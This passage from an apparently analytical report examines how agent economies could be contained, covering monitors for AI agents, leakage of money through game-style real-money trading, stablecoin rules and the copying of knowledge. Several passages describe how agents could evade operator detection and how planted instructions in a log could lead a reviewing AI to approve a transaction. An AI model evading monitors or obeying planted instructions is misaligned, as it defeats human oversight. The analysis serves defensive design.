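where λ is the component's level of caution. Suppose λ is 0.5 and two applicants both have an estimate of 0.5. If the uncertainty is 0.30 for one and 0.65 for the other, their scores are 0.35 and 0.175. A lender that requires 0.25 would accept the first and reject the second.

Every component passed its own fairness check throughout the simulation, which tested only whether applicants with the same score got the same decision. But the components all responded to a shared signal about loan losses by becoming more cautious, and the gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 0.05 to 0.41. With an added monitor that tracked the overall gap and reduced some components' authority when it grew too wide, the gap stayed at 0.052.

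The simulation can't show how often such harm occurs or how well a real monitor would work, because it was designed to produce this problem and its monitor had direct access to the gap. It does show that inspecting agents one at a time can miss a harm completely. A full log would contain the decisions needed to calculate the gap, but someone would have to think to calculate it and know which group each applicant belonged to. In an agent economy, the 200 components might also belong to 200 competing companies, none of which could see the overall gap.

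### Letting AI read the logs

Human staff could not check half a million alarms a day at a reasonable cost, but AI might be able to. Suppose a second AI system, as accurate as the first detector, reviewed every alarm in the earlier example. If the two made their mistakes independently, 9,801 correct alarms and about 2,500 false ones would remain. Almost 80% of the remaining alarms would be correct, and about 260 people could check them all.

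Assuming that the two systems make independent errors is generous, because systems that learned from similar data may both flag the same unusual but honest business. If the second system cleared only half of the false alarms, fewer than 4% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Giving the second system different information, such as the owner's past trade, might help more than giving it a better model.

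de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues tested another way to read logs automatically. Their monitor compares the mix of actions that a group of agents takes with the mix its owner expects. It gives a score of 1 if the two are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. In a second simulation, this monitor typically raised an alarm 65 steps before the agents' behaviour broke a rule, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. Both were set to raise false alarms in at most 5% of normal runs.

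The researchers had arranged for the agents' harmless behaviour to change first, which favoured the broader monitor. Agents that began with the prohibited action would give no such warning, and the monitor could miss harm that left the overall mix of behaviour unchanged. In a fast-growing agent economy, that mix would also change for legitimate reasons, so the economy's owner would have to keep revising what counted as normal.

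Anthropic's searches of its own test records in 2026 offer some evidence of how reliable large-scale review is. The first search missed one of the four intrusions that the company eventually identified. The second covered far more records than people could read and found nothing else as serious. Four cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the second search's results don't show how much it missed. The company was also looking for a type of event it already knew about, which is easier than looking for an unknown trick in records from many firms.

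An AI that reviews transaction logs can itself be attacked. Tomašev and colleagues warn that attackers can plant instructions in a web page or database for an agent to follow when it reads them. Attackers could do the same in a log, for example by using a payment reference to tell the reviewing system to treat the transaction as approved. A long conversation between agents leaves much more room for such instructions than an order to sell 500 shares.

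### The price in privacy

The CAT is useful to regulators, but it drew objections over privacy and security. Randall reports that the American Securities Association, a trade group, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" and warned of government surveillance and foreign hackers. A lapse in the SEC's handling of sensitive data strengthened calls to remove details of individual investors. In January 2026 the SEC approved a change that ended the collection of names, addresses and birth years and let the exchanges delete those already in the database. According to the SEC, regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's orders but must ask a broker for the customer's name. The change removed the automatic link from each order to the person behind it, which was part of what the SEC had wanted after the flash crash.

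Agents' logs would reveal far more than records of share orders do. A personal assistant's messages might mention an illness, a divorce or the most its user can afford to pay in rent. Businesses would worry about exposing their costs and customer lists. Principals who disliked this exposure, including those with little to hide, would have another reason to trade outside the sandbox.

An append-only ledger makes the problem worse, because nobody can remove an entry without breaking the chain. Designers could store the messages elsewhere and put only their fingerprints on the ledger. An operator could then delete a conversation when a user asked, and the remaining fingerprint would prove only that some text had existed. But an operator could also destroy evidence and claim to be protecting a user's privacy, unless an independent party kept a copy for a fixed time.

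Tomašev and colleagues would limit access to market-wide reports of incidents and weaknesses to vetted people and designated monitoring systems, so that attackers couldn't learn from them. Full transaction logs would need at least as much protection, including from the marketplace's operator. A company that runs a marketplace and also sells in it could read its customers' negotiations and learn the most each would pay.

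## Did online worlds with one operator and full records keep their money inside?

The companies that run online games control the games' economies more tightly than any government controls its banks. In a large role-playing game, thousands of players fight, trade and gather treasure in a shared world on the company's servers. The company issues the currency, writes the rules of trade and can delete any account. It also keeps detailed records. The log of Lineage, a popular Korean game, gives the time and place of each event, the characters involved and what they exchanged.

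Designers of the early games intended their currencies to have value only within the game, like Monopoly money. Around 1999, players began auctioning game goods on sites such as eBay. Most operators prohibited this real-money trading, but it grew into an industry worth billions of dollars a year.

### A sale in two halves

*Knowledge Map of the Virtual Economy* (Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist, 2011) describes a typical $100 order for World of Warcraft gold, the game's currency. The buyer has a busy job and has fallen behind his friends in the game. He finds a Chinese retailer's website and pays through PayPal. The retailer has run out of gold, so it offers $68 to any producer who can supply some. The owner of a studio with ten employees who play the game for a living transfers the gold to the retailer's character, and the retailer's staff send it to the buyer by in-game mail.

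PayPal keeps $2 of the $100, the retailer $30 and the studio $45, while the worker who gathered the gold earns $23. The game's log records none of these payments, only that one character gave gold to another, as a friend might. The two sides can also disguise the transfer as a lopsided trade, in which the buyer receives a large amount of gold in exchange for a bucket.

Security staff therefore have to watch for players with a history of suspicious trades, as *Challenges of Securing Massively Multiplayer Online Games* (2023) explains. Some players avoid this scrutiny by building up a valuable account and selling the account itself. The buyer needs only the password, so no goods move inside the game.

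Companies could use the same method to take value out of a sandbox economy. One company pays another $1,000 by bank transfer. The second company's agent then gives the first's agent 10,000 credits, or sells it an expensive service for one credit. The second company has turned its credits into dollars without using an exit point the operator controls.

### Billions of dollars in outside sales

Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist estimated that outside sellers made $3.0 billion in sales worldwide in 2009, about a quarter of what the game companies earned. They multiplied the number of paying players in each region by the share who bought from outside sellers (22% to 25% in surveys) and by yearly spending per buyer, which they put at $369 in rich countries and $87.50 in developing ones.

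By their own method, the total should be higher. Their $578 million for Europe, North America and Japan matches the spending figure for developing countries. With the figure for rich countries, the region's 30 million players would have spent

30 million × 0.22 × $369 ≈ $2.4 billion

and the worldwide total would be about $4.9 billion.

From the lower total, Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist estimated that the industry employed about 100,000 full-time players, or anywhere from 70,000 to 200,000 depending on wages. Scientific American's *Gaming for Profits* instead gives more than 400,000 workers and at least $1 billion in annual trade. Trade of $1 billion would be only $2,500 per worker, less than the average yearly wage of about $2,800 that Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist assumed, so either the trade was much larger than $1 billion or the workforce was smaller.

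### Finding the traders in the log

*No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2018) looked for real-money sales in about six million trades made in Lineage between April 2015 and June 2016. One of the researchers worked for NCSOFT, the game's operator.

They looked at groups of traders because a single sale looks like a gift. For each week, they drew a network in which every character was a point and every trade was a line. They used an algorithm to find clusters of characters who traded mostly with one another, sorted the clusters by shape, then checked how the members played, earned and spent.

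Most ordinary players belonged to one giant cluster. Professional sellers often formed a star, in which many characters passed their earnings to a few central ones. Another group formed long chains. Lineage penalised characters who used its shops more than forty times a week, so a trader near the limit gave all its goods to another character and took them back a week later. These players were already staying just below a fixed limit, as Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to do.

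The researchers counted trades between sellers' clusters and ordinary players' clusters as real-money sales. These made up 5% of all trades. Using prices from outside websites, they valued the sales at about $60 million a year, a quarter of Lineage's official revenue in 2014.

They had no payment records, so they could not calculate how many of the trades they flagged were real sales, or how many sales they missed. Instead, they compared their weekly count with listings on the two websites that dominated the Korean market. The correlation was 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match, while other trades between clusters showed almost no correlation with the listings. The method evidently detected something real, but its count explained only about 22% of the weekly variation in the listings.

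Bans provided another check. NCSOFT had banned 66% of the users in large stars for running bots (programs that play the game automatically), compared with 11% in the chains and 10% in the giant cluster. The chain traders may not have used bots, so their low ban rate doesn't show that they weren't selling for real money.

*Multimodal Game Bot Detection using User Behavioral Characteristics* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) reported a much higher score on a different problem, identifying bots in Aion, another NCSOFT game, with 96% accuracy. But only 7,702 of the 49,739 characters were bots, so a program that labelled every character human would have been 84.5% accurate. The researchers also treated the company's list of banned bots as correct, so any bot the company had missed would have counted as human.

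Investigators can at least narrow the search by looking at gifts of money. Woo, Kwon and colleagues (2011) found in *What Can Free Money Tell Us on the Virtual Black Market?* that such gifts made up 1.9% of trades but 62% of the money that moved in one month of Aion records. There were 4,719 of them, about 157 a day, which a small team could review. The 62% includes some double counting, because gold that passes from a worker to a broker to a buyer appears as two gifts. Even with better software, detection remains difficult. Researchers at the Chinese game company NetEase, which uses its own detector in several games, still called it "a challenging task" in *MVAN* (Tao, Lin and colleagues, 2019).

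### The banks of Second Life

In Second Life, a virtual world run by the American company Linden Lab, users bought land, built things and sold them to one another in Linden dollars. They could buy this currency with real money and change it back, at about 270 Linden dollars to one US dollar. Users also opened unlicensed, unsupervised banks. Many offered interest of up to 60%, and some spent the deposits on gambling and land deals in Second Life, according to Route Fifty's *Pretend banks, real economic collapse* (2008).

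In the summer of 2007, Linden Lab banned gambling in Second Life, which removed about 5% of its economy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Financial Woes in Second Life* (2007). In August, a run by depositors brought down Ginko Financial, the best-known bank in Second Life. Linden dollars could be exchanged for US dollars, so the losses were real, and a customer with 100,000 Linden dollars in the bank stood to lose about US$370.

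Linden Lab operated the currency and could see it move between accounts, but it said it could not predict which bank would fail or when. Transfer records show how much a bank has taken in, but not what its investments are worth or how many customers will want their money back on the same day.

Second Life's operator decided that it "can't start acting as" a banking regulator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Banking Crisis Hits Second Life*. From 22 January 2008, it banned anyone from offering interest or a direct return on investments without a government registration or a bank charter. Princeton CITP's *Second Life Welcomes Bank Regulators* notes that the company had until then tried to avoid involvement with real-world regulators. Under the new rule, it relied on them to decide who was fit to run a bank.

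The announcement set off runs on the remaining banks. One of them, JT Financial, shut its cash machines for a time and then limited withdrawals. The operator of an agent market could likewise require a real licence from any agent that took deposits, but doing so would be much safer before the first deposit than after thousands of principals had money at stake.

### Q coins in the real economy

The Chinese company Tencent designed and sold Q coins as payment for its own online services, but they began to serve as money outside that closed system. According to the game designer Koster (2009), they became popular enough that people used them to buy real goods, and some regarded them as safe enough for savings.

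Fourteen ministries and the central bank responded by jointly warning that virtual currencies threatened the "real economic and financial order", La Passerelle's *QQ* reports. To prevent money laundering, they told companies to stop trading the coins. Tencent replied that it had never aimed to mint money. Barboza (2009) reports that officials also worried that online currencies could become an alternative to the renminbi, China's official currency.

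In June 2009, the ministries of commerce and culture issued a more precise rule. People could spend a virtual currency only on virtual goods and services from the company that issued the currency, as Mondaq's *New Online Game Regulations Aim to Tidy Up China's Online Game Sector* explains. Enforcing the rule did not require finding hidden transfers, because a shop has to tell customers that it accepts Q coins, and an inspector can find the shop as easily as they can.

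Koster points out that the rule protected the official currency but did not address gold farming, the business of gathering game currency to sell. Informants told Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist that companies selling gold had not found regulation a problem in practice. The sellers were small, inconspicuous firms, and their customers paid real money for something that stayed inside a game. A similar rule for an agent currency could keep ordinary shops from accepting it, but it would not stop two companies from settling a private sale by bank transfer.

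### What reduced outside trade

Most operators closed sellers' accounts. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist found that sellers treated new accounts as a normal business cost and could also buy stolen ones cheaply. Buyers had more to lose. Jagex, the British company behind the game RuneScape, permanently banned some who had spent years building up their characters, according to its *Bots and Real-World Trading Update*.

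The courts gave operators limited help. In 2007 South Korea made it a crime to sell game goods obtained with bots, punishable by up to five years in prison. But in 2009 its Supreme Court acquitted two sellers because nobody had shown that their currency came from anything but normal play.

Operators can also bind an item to the first account that picks it up, so that its owner can't pass it on. Koster (2007) argues that this would end real-money trading only if operators bound every item in the game and also stopped players from healing one another or fighting together, because players could otherwise sell that help. Agents exist largely to perform services for others, so a sandbox with the same restrictions would leave them nothing to trade.

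Jagex tried a less drastic version in the winter of 2007–08. Under the rules in its *Trade and Drop Changes*, no player could gain or lose more than 3,000 coins through uneven trades in any 15 minutes. Before applying this limit to every player, Jagex closed the other routes it had found for delivering gold. A seller could have lost a duel on purpose or dropped the gold for a customer to pick up. Jagex limited duel stakes, hid valuable dropped items from other players and removed open combat from an area called the wilderness.

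The limits also stopped honest players from giving their friends valuable gifts. In *A Word About Our Updates*, Jagex asked players to suggest ways to make the new system work instead of demanding the old one back. When Jagex held a vote on restoring free trade, players cast a million votes in 17 hours, according to the RuneScape Wiki. Jagex lifted the limits in February 2011, as Engadget's *RuneScape's wilderness PvP and free trade have returned* (2011) reports.

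Jagex later brought back a limit on giving away coins, but only for new free accounts, which it said were the source of most gold farming. These accounts could give away 25,000 coins a day, according to Jagex's *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures*, while the old rule had allowed up to 288,000.

Jagex told the trade magazine MCV that wealth from gold farming in RuneScape had fallen by more than 80% after it began competing with the gold sellers, according to *Jagex chokes RuneScape gold farmers with Bonds system*. It competed by selling Bonds, which cost £3 each and gave the holder 14 days of membership. A player short of gold could buy a Bond and trade it for game goods with someone who wanted free membership. The 80% figure is the company's own, from soon after the launch, so it doesn't show whether the sellers later recovered.

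Bonds let real money into the game without giving players an official way to take any out. Jagex kept the £3, and the player who gave up the gold received membership. The operator of an agent market could similarly sell credits to principals who need them. That would take customers away from outside sellers, although anyone holding unwanted credits would still have a reason to sell them for dollars.

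Other operators were more tolerant. The publishers of Ultima Online welcomed outside trade, and in 2005 Sony opened an official marketplace where, for a fee, players of some of its games could sell goods for real money. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist judge that such a marketplace leaves plenty of business for professional sellers because it makes customers easier to reach. They found that outside sellers had far fewer opportunities in games where the operator sold the goods itself.

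### How agent markets would differ

An industry expert told Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist that bots produced half of the gold retailers sold, human workers produced 30%, and thieves stole the rest. But people organised the business, and the bots were crude. In Aion, 60% of them harvested more than 5,000 items a day, while a human could hardly manage 1,000. An agent that understood how the operator looked for sellers could slow down, vary its routine and make conversation. Capable agents could therefore probably evade an operator better than the gold sellers in these games did.

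The sums were also small. The average seller's account in Lineage took in about $209 a week, too little to pay for much legal advice or custom software. If millions of dollars were at stake, sellers could afford better ways to hide their sales, though an operator could also justify spending more on investigators.

Lopsided trades between agents would be harder to recognise. Jagex could enforce its 3,000-coin limit because RuneScape's items were standard goods with known market prices. If one agent pays another 500 credits to review a contract, the operator may have no way to tell whether the price is fair or the review is cover for a payment made elsewhere.

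Game companies also had to keep their customers happy, and gold farmers often paid for subscriptions, so strict enforcement could reduce the companies' revenue. Private operators of agent markets would face a similar conflict of interest. A game can survive a good deal of leakage, since the usual harm is inflation and annoyed players, but a sandbox meant to contain dangerous agents can tolerate much less.

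Bans could be harder to evade in agent markets than in RuneScape, where sellers could open another free account after every ban. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to have a verified owner. A ban could then apply to the owner and all of the owner's agents, and the owner would need a new identity to return.

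## Can identity checks and payment rules hold money inside an agent economy?

When players sold game gold for dollars, the game company could see the gold change hands and PayPal could see the payment, but neither could see both sides of the trade. Operators of agent markets would have an easier job if payment firms identified everyone who took money out. The law requires some of those firms to identify their customers, but money can leave for a long time through routes that bypass them.

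### Three ways to withdraw a dollar

Suppose a translator's agent earns $1 by translating a customs form for the furniture maker's agent. The marketplace adds $1 in credits to the translator's balance, and the translator asks the operator to redeem them. The operator knows which job earned the credits and can refuse to pay.

American law probably requires the operator to know its customers too. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that in 2013 FinCEN classed businesses that exchange or administer virtual currencies as money transmitters, but not ordinary users. An operator that issues credits and buys them back for dollars looks like an administrator. Money transmitters must have procedures for verifying customers and collect identifying information on transfers above $3,000, according to FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification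 Program* (2026).

The marketplace might instead hold no money and only keep a tally of what users owe. The furniture maker's agent could then settle the $1 by card. The card issuer has already checked the furniture maker's identity, and the translator's payment company has checked the translator's. The furniture maker can also dispute the charge later. But if the payment company charges 30 cents plus 2.9%, the translator loses about 33 cents of the dollar to fees.

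The third option is to send a stablecoin to a self-held wallet. Such a wallet is software that stores a private key, the secret code that authorises payments from a blockchain address. The translator, or the agent itself, can create a wallet in seconds without opening an account.

| Step | Who checks identity | Who can block or reverse | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits: the marketplace adds $1 to the balance | The operator | The operator | Both agents, the job and the price |
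| Credits: the operator pays the translator's bank | The operator and the bank | The operator until it pays, then the banks within limits | The translator's name and account |
| Card: the furniture maker's agent pays | The card issuer, when it opened the account | The issuer can decline, and the furniture maker can dispute | The card, seller, amount and any signed mandate |
| Card: the payment company pays the translator's bank | The payment company and the bank | The payment company and the bank | The translator's name and account |
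| Stablecoin: the marketplace pays a self-held wallet | Possibly nobody | The marketplace before it pays, then the issuer by freezing the token | Two addresses, the amount and the time |
| Stablecoin: that wallet pays another | Nobody | The issuer, by freezing the token | Two addresses, the amount and the time |
| Stablecoin: the last holder sells it and withdraws dollars | The exchange and the bank | The exchange and the bank | The last holder's name and account |

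The first two routes end with a check on the person who earned the money, while the stablecoin route ends with one on the token's last holder, who may never have dealt with the translator.

### How agents pay

Web servers have long had a code, 402, that means "Payment Required", but hardly any website used it. In 2025 the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase built a payment protocol, x402, around the code. Gong describes x402 as a way for agents to buy digital services with stablecoins inside an ordinary web request.

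Suppose the translator's agent needs a dictionary entry that costs one cent. It requests the page, and the dictionary's server returns code 402 with the price, the accepted token and the address to pay. The agent's wallet signs a short-lived, single-use authorisation to pay one cent to that address. The agent then repeats its request with the signature attached. The server checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and returns the page.

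Sellers never have to learn who the buyer is, and many leave the checking and submitting of payments to another company, called a facilitator. A facilitator can refuse payments from a suspicious address but can't redirect the money, because the signature covers the amount and the recipient. Facilitators could enforce controls, but only weakly, because a seller who loses business to refusals can switch to another facilitator or submit payments directly.

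Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with a different problem, proving that the owner approved a purchase. In the version Google introduced in September 2025, the proof consists of cryptographically signed documents called mandates. If the furniture maker is present, it signs a cart mandate that fixes the goods and the price. If it wants the agent to buy alone, it signs an intent mandate in advance, such as "a translation for under $2 by Friday". The card network and issuer can also receive a payment mandate, which shows them that an agent was involved. AP2 does not move money itself, so the payment can go by card, bank transfer or stablecoin.

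Visa and Mastercard announced their own agent schemes in 2025. These schemes replace the customer's card number with a substitute that the network can tie to one agent and to the cardholder's spending limits. The issuer can cancel the substitute without cancelling the card. The payment still travels between firms that check their customers' identities, so the schemes let agents make purchases without creating a new way for money to leave the agent economy.

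Reliable figures for agents' spending are scarce. *Dollar Statecraft in the Internet Financial System* (Tarbert, 2026) cites Federal Reserve staff estimates that the whole stablecoin market was worth about $317 billion in April 2026, over 50% more than in early 2025. Tarbert is president of Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC. FinCEN notes, however, that most legitimate users hold stablecoins to store value or to trade other digital assets. Allen and colleagues find that cryptocurrency is still not widely used for payments, and they want its supporters to measure its benefits for agents instead of only showing that it can work.

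Counts of x402 payments can be particularly misleading. A developer who tests a product by having two agents pass the same cent back and forth 100,000 times a day adds 100,000 payments and $1,000 of volume to the public record each day, although nobody has bought anything. Someone who wants a new service to look popular can do the same, and the ledger doesn't show that one person owns both wallets. The number of independent buyers would be a better measure, but counting them requires identity checks that these payments lack.

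### What a check establishes when the customer is software

In June 2026, FinCEN and four other federal agencies proposed identity checks for stablecoin issuers similar to those for banks. Before opening an account, an issuer would have to collect the customer's name, address, identification number and date of birth, or date of formation for a company. The issuer could not accept a post office box or virtual office as the physical address. This would make it harder to use an invented company to conceal an agent.

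These details describe people and organisations. An agent has no legal personality, so the customer is whoever opens the account for it. A successful check identifies that customer, but it doesn't show what the customer asked the agent to do, how much the agent may spend or whether an attacker has since taken control of it.

An AP2 mandate shows that someone with a particular key approved a purchase within certain limits, but a bank or another trusted party still has to connect the key to a person. A payment from a self-held wallet proves only that a person or program had the key, not who owns the wallet or what the owner authorized.

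Checks can also stop at an intermediary. If a platform keeps the money of 10,000 users in one bank account in its own name, the bank may have checked only the platform. Similarly, many stablecoin issuers deal directly with only a few large companies, often exchanges, which supply everyone else.

A further proposal from November 2026 would make permanent an exemption that lets banks skip identifying a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, each time it opens another account, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). A company that opened separate accounts for 500 agents would therefore not have to go through the check 500 times. That makes sense if the purpose is to identify the owners, since repeat checks would find the same people, but it also means that the number of checks doesn't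 show how many agents there are.

American Banker's *Circle* quotes an expert who finds the payment itself uninteresting. The hard questions are who authorised the agent, where and how much it can spend, and who is responsible if something goes wrong. Today's identity checks were not designed to answer them.

### Know your agent

Proposals known as "know your agent" would apply identity checks to the software as well as its owner. Gong wants market participants to be able to establish who authorised an action, what mandate limited it, which counterparty the agent chose and whether that counterparty delivered. A bank could then treat an agent that may spend $50 a week on stationery differently from one that may move a company's reserves, even if both have the same owner.

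Someone has to store this information where other agents can find it. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, uses three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file that describes its services. Customers leave feedback in the reputation registry, and independent checkers record their results in the validation registry.

An entry in the identity registry shows that today's agent has the same number as last month's. It doesn't show who owns the agent, because anyone can register one without proving their identity. One person could register 1,000 agents and have each praise 20 others, producing 20,000 favourable reviews. Buyers could ignore reviews from agents they don't trust, but they would then need another way to decide which agents to trust.

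A registry could require a certificate from a bank that has already identified the agent's owner. The certificate need not reveal the owner's name to every trading partner, as long as the bank would disclose it to a court. American regulators are considering how such digital credentials might fit into identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *FinCEN Leads Govt Agencies in Customer ID Rules for Stablecoin Issuers*. If registration were voluntary and few sellers consulted the registry, it would mostly list agents whose owners don't mind being identified.

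### The rules in December 2026

The main American law on stablecoins, the GENIUS Act of July 2025, takes effect on 18 January 2027. It requires issuers to back each token with safe assets, redeem it at face value and comply with anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws. Trading platforms will face limits on selling foreign stablecoins from the same date, and from July 2028 they may not sell tokens from unlicensed issuers.

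The Block's *US regulators miss GENIUS Act's one-year deadline for final stablecoin rules* (2026) reports that regulators missed the Act's July 2026 deadline. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, finished its main rule in October. The rule covers reserves, redemption, custody and supervision but leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking with the Treasury, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). The rules on money laundering and sanctions, which matter more for containing agents, are therefore less advanced.

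The June proposal on identity checks covers only an issuer's direct customers. Holding a token or sending it between wallets would not make someone a customer. The agencies considered requiring issuers to identify every user but judged this "nearly impossible". Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, describes this rejection as preliminary. Someone who bought a token elsewhere could become a customer by redeeming it with the issuer, and the agencies asked for comments on how to handle such cases.

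The proposed sanctions rules reach further. Issuers would need the technical ability to block, freeze and reject forbidden transactions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*. America's Credit Unions, a trade association, notes that these controls would have to cover transfers between other people as well as the issuer's own transactions, so an issuer might have to freeze the tokens of someone it had no duty to identify.

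The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to stablecoins since 2024. If a token tracks a single official currency, its issuer must be a bank or a licensed electronic money institution and must redeem the token at face value. Under a companion regulation, an exchange that moves more than €1,000 between a customer's account and that customer's self-held wallet must check that the customer controls the wallet. The rule doesn't cover later transfers between that wallet and other self-held wallets.

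The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, also places the duties on intermediaries. Exchanges must pass on the names of senders and recipients, much as banks do. A payment between two self-held wallets involves no intermediary to pass on these names. The FATF expects countries to assess the risk of such payments and lets them impose restrictions, such as limits on exchanges' dealings with self-held wallets.

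On 2 September 2026, the House Financial Services Committee discussed agents that move money at a hearing on the American economy. Representative Bill Foster argued that a legally traceable person must stand behind any agent that operates in finance, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money*. Tarbert warned that without American rules, agents might use offshore dollar stablecoins with weaker backing, or another currency. He agreed that the contracts that trigger payments between agents needed more work and said that the industry was in the "early innings".

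Tarbert has a commercial interest in rules that favour American issuers, but the warning about offshore tokens is plausible. Supervisors could still track such tokens on a public ledger, but they would lose direct access to the issuer's books, reserves and managers, and with it much of their ability to have a token frozen.

### Few exits or endless payments

Supporters of existing regulation can argue that agents' owners eventually want to pay rent, wages and taxes, mostly in ordinary money, and need an exchange, an issuer or a bank to get it. These businesses are far fewer than agents, already hold licences and employ staff to look for suspicious customers. Banks and card networks also have verified customers and connections to millions of shops, so agents may never need another payment system. On this view, the financial perimeter already does most of what a sandbox's border is supposed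 to do.

The opposing view is that two agents with self-held wallets, which need no account, can pay each other for years without approaching an exit.

The disagreement depends partly on how often money changes hands before somebody cashes it out. Let *q* be the chance that the recipient of a payment converts it to ordinary money instead of spending it within the agent economy. The average number of payments a dollar makes before it leaves is then

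1 ÷ *q*

If *q* is 50%, each dollar is used in two payments, and a check at the exit identifies one of the two recipients. If *q* is 2%, each dollar is used in 50 payments, and the check identifies one recipient in 50. The ledger would show the other 49 payments, but without names.

Small payments also fall below the thresholds in the rules for money transmitters. The duty to collect information applies only to single transfers above $3,000, and an agent would have to make 300,000 one-cent payments to move that much. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN has withdrawn a plan to lower the threshold substantially for cross-border transfers and extend it to cryptocurrency, though even a $250 threshold would not cover one-cent payments.

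Agents can't keep all their money circulating among themselves indefinitely, because they have costs in the outside world. Suppose the translator's agent earns $100 in stablecoins. It pays $60 to the company that rents it computing power and $30 to other agents, and keeps $10. The computing company has to pay for electricity and staff, so it sells its $60 in stablecoins through an exchange.

That money has left through a regulated exit, as the first view predicts. But the exchange has checked a respectable computing company and learned nothing about the translator or the agent. The agent has spent its earnings on something it needs without cashing out. A check at the exit would have caught the translator withdrawing stolen money, but not an agent paying to keep itself running. To identify the agent's owner, the computing company would have to check its own customers.

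Financial rules are therefore much better at stopping people from getting rich through an agent economy than at stopping agents from operating in one, which helps tax authorities more than sandbox designers. Freezing tokens reaches further than identity checks, but an issuer can freeze only its own token, and only after someone has identified a suspicious address. If an agent has already swapped its stablecoins for bitcoin, the issuer can't freeze the bitcoin.

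### Money that never cashes out

An agent economy can affect outside markets even if its owners never convert their tokens. Suppose people send agents $10 million in stablecoins each month, and holders cash out 2% of the total each month. The total stops growing when the two flows are equal:

$10 million ÷ 0.02 = $500 million

The issuers must hold $500 million in reserves against these tokens, largely in bank deposits and short-term government debt. If the money came from people's bank accounts, some banks may have lost deposits that funded loans. The effect is small so far, since stablecoin issuers held less than 1% of US government debt in September 2025. It would be larger if agents became major customers. A sudden rush to redeem tokens could also force issuers to sell reserve assets.

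Owners can also use tokens in regulated finance without selling them. Tarbert describes a customer who used USDC as collateral for a futures position in July 2026. An owner with $1 million in tokens might also borrow $700,000 in ordinary money against them and buy a house. The lender would identify the owner, so this is still a regulated exit, but a monitor that tracked only token sales would miss it.

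The US accounting standards body has moved towards letting companies count some stablecoins as cash equivalents. If suppliers, landlords and employees also accept them, holders will have less reason to exchange them for bank deposits. Good regulation may speed this up, because a token with sound reserves and guaranteed redemption is safer to keep. The GENIUS Act could therefore make stablecoins safer for their users while reducing how many transactions pass through an identity check.

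A sandbox operator can restrict payments before money reaches an exit. It can keep private keys away from its agents and make all payments through a service it controls. It could also issue a currency that moves only between approved wallets. A smart contract, a blockchain program that can allow or refuse transfers, would enforce that rule. Stablecoin issuers already use such contracts to prohibit some transactions. If the operator verified the owner of every approved wallet, all 50 payments in the earlier example would have named parties, not only the last one.

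The computing company would then have to join the scheme or demand payment in dollars, and either way the operator would know which agent the company was supplying. The operator would also take on the work that American regulators thought nearly impossible for stablecoin issuers, but only for a market it had chosen to run rather than for everyone in the world who might hold a token. Its rules would still not cover an owner who kept a second wallet elsewhere and asked customers to pay into it.

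## What leaves an agent economy besides money?

Knowledge can leave a sandbox economy without changing any balance. If somebody copies out a company's procedure worth $1 million, the company still has the procedure, whereas sending out $1 million would reduce its balance by that amount. Most financial controls start from a balance or a payment, so they have nothing to check when knowledge leaves.

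### Two ledgers

Suppose the furniture maker has $5 million in cash, its agent has worked out a way of packing lorries that is worth $1 million, and an outsider starts with neither.

| | At the start | After a $1 million transfer | After the outsider copies the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker's cash | $5 million | $4 million | $5 million |
| Furniture maker's copies of the procedure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
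| Outsider's cash | $0 | $1 million | $0 |
| Outsider's copies of the procedure | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The transfer leaves the total at $5 million, so any dollar missing from one account must be in another. Investigators can look for it there, and a court can order its return. Copying changes neither cash balance. The outsider can promise to delete its copy, but the furniture maker can't check whether another exists.

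The furniture maker may still lose money later if a rival packs its lorries just as well and cuts its prices. The furniture maker's accounts will then show falling sales, as they would after ordinary competition.

Digital money is also only data, but a blockchain rejects any second payment made with the same token. People can ship physical goods without checking a ledger. A software company can imitate the blockchain by making its program require authorization from a server every time it runs, but that doesn't help once a rival has understood the method and written its own program.

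### Information and code

In one scenario from Tomašev and colleagues, a robot's agent is deciding whether to take a job. To help judge whether the price is fair, it buys a summary from another agent that has the locations of all the other robots. The researchers suggest that a blockchain could let the seller prove how much information it had gathered. This would help the buyer judge the summary's quality, but it wouldn't stop the buyer from passing the summary on.

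Some information is so short that no limit on message size can keep it in. A forecast that copper will rise next week needs only one bit, for up or down. The forecast can also leave without a message, because other traders may notice when the forecaster's agent starts buying copper.

Agents can also share code, including tools and skill files, which contain written instructions for a particular task and sometimes a program. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to borrow or buy skills from one another. They also warn that a network of limited agents could suddenly become much more capable if somebody introduced a better orchestrator, the program that divides a task among them. If someone copied that orchestrator out of a sandbox, agents outside could gain the same capabilities, even though no agent or money had left.

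Methods for using agents in cyberattacks have already spread widely. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI had carried out attacks autonomously. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can download frameworks, such as PentAGI, that reproduce much of the necessary code. Some attackers may have worked out the method themselves, and no ledger would show which ones did.

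### How distillation copies an ability

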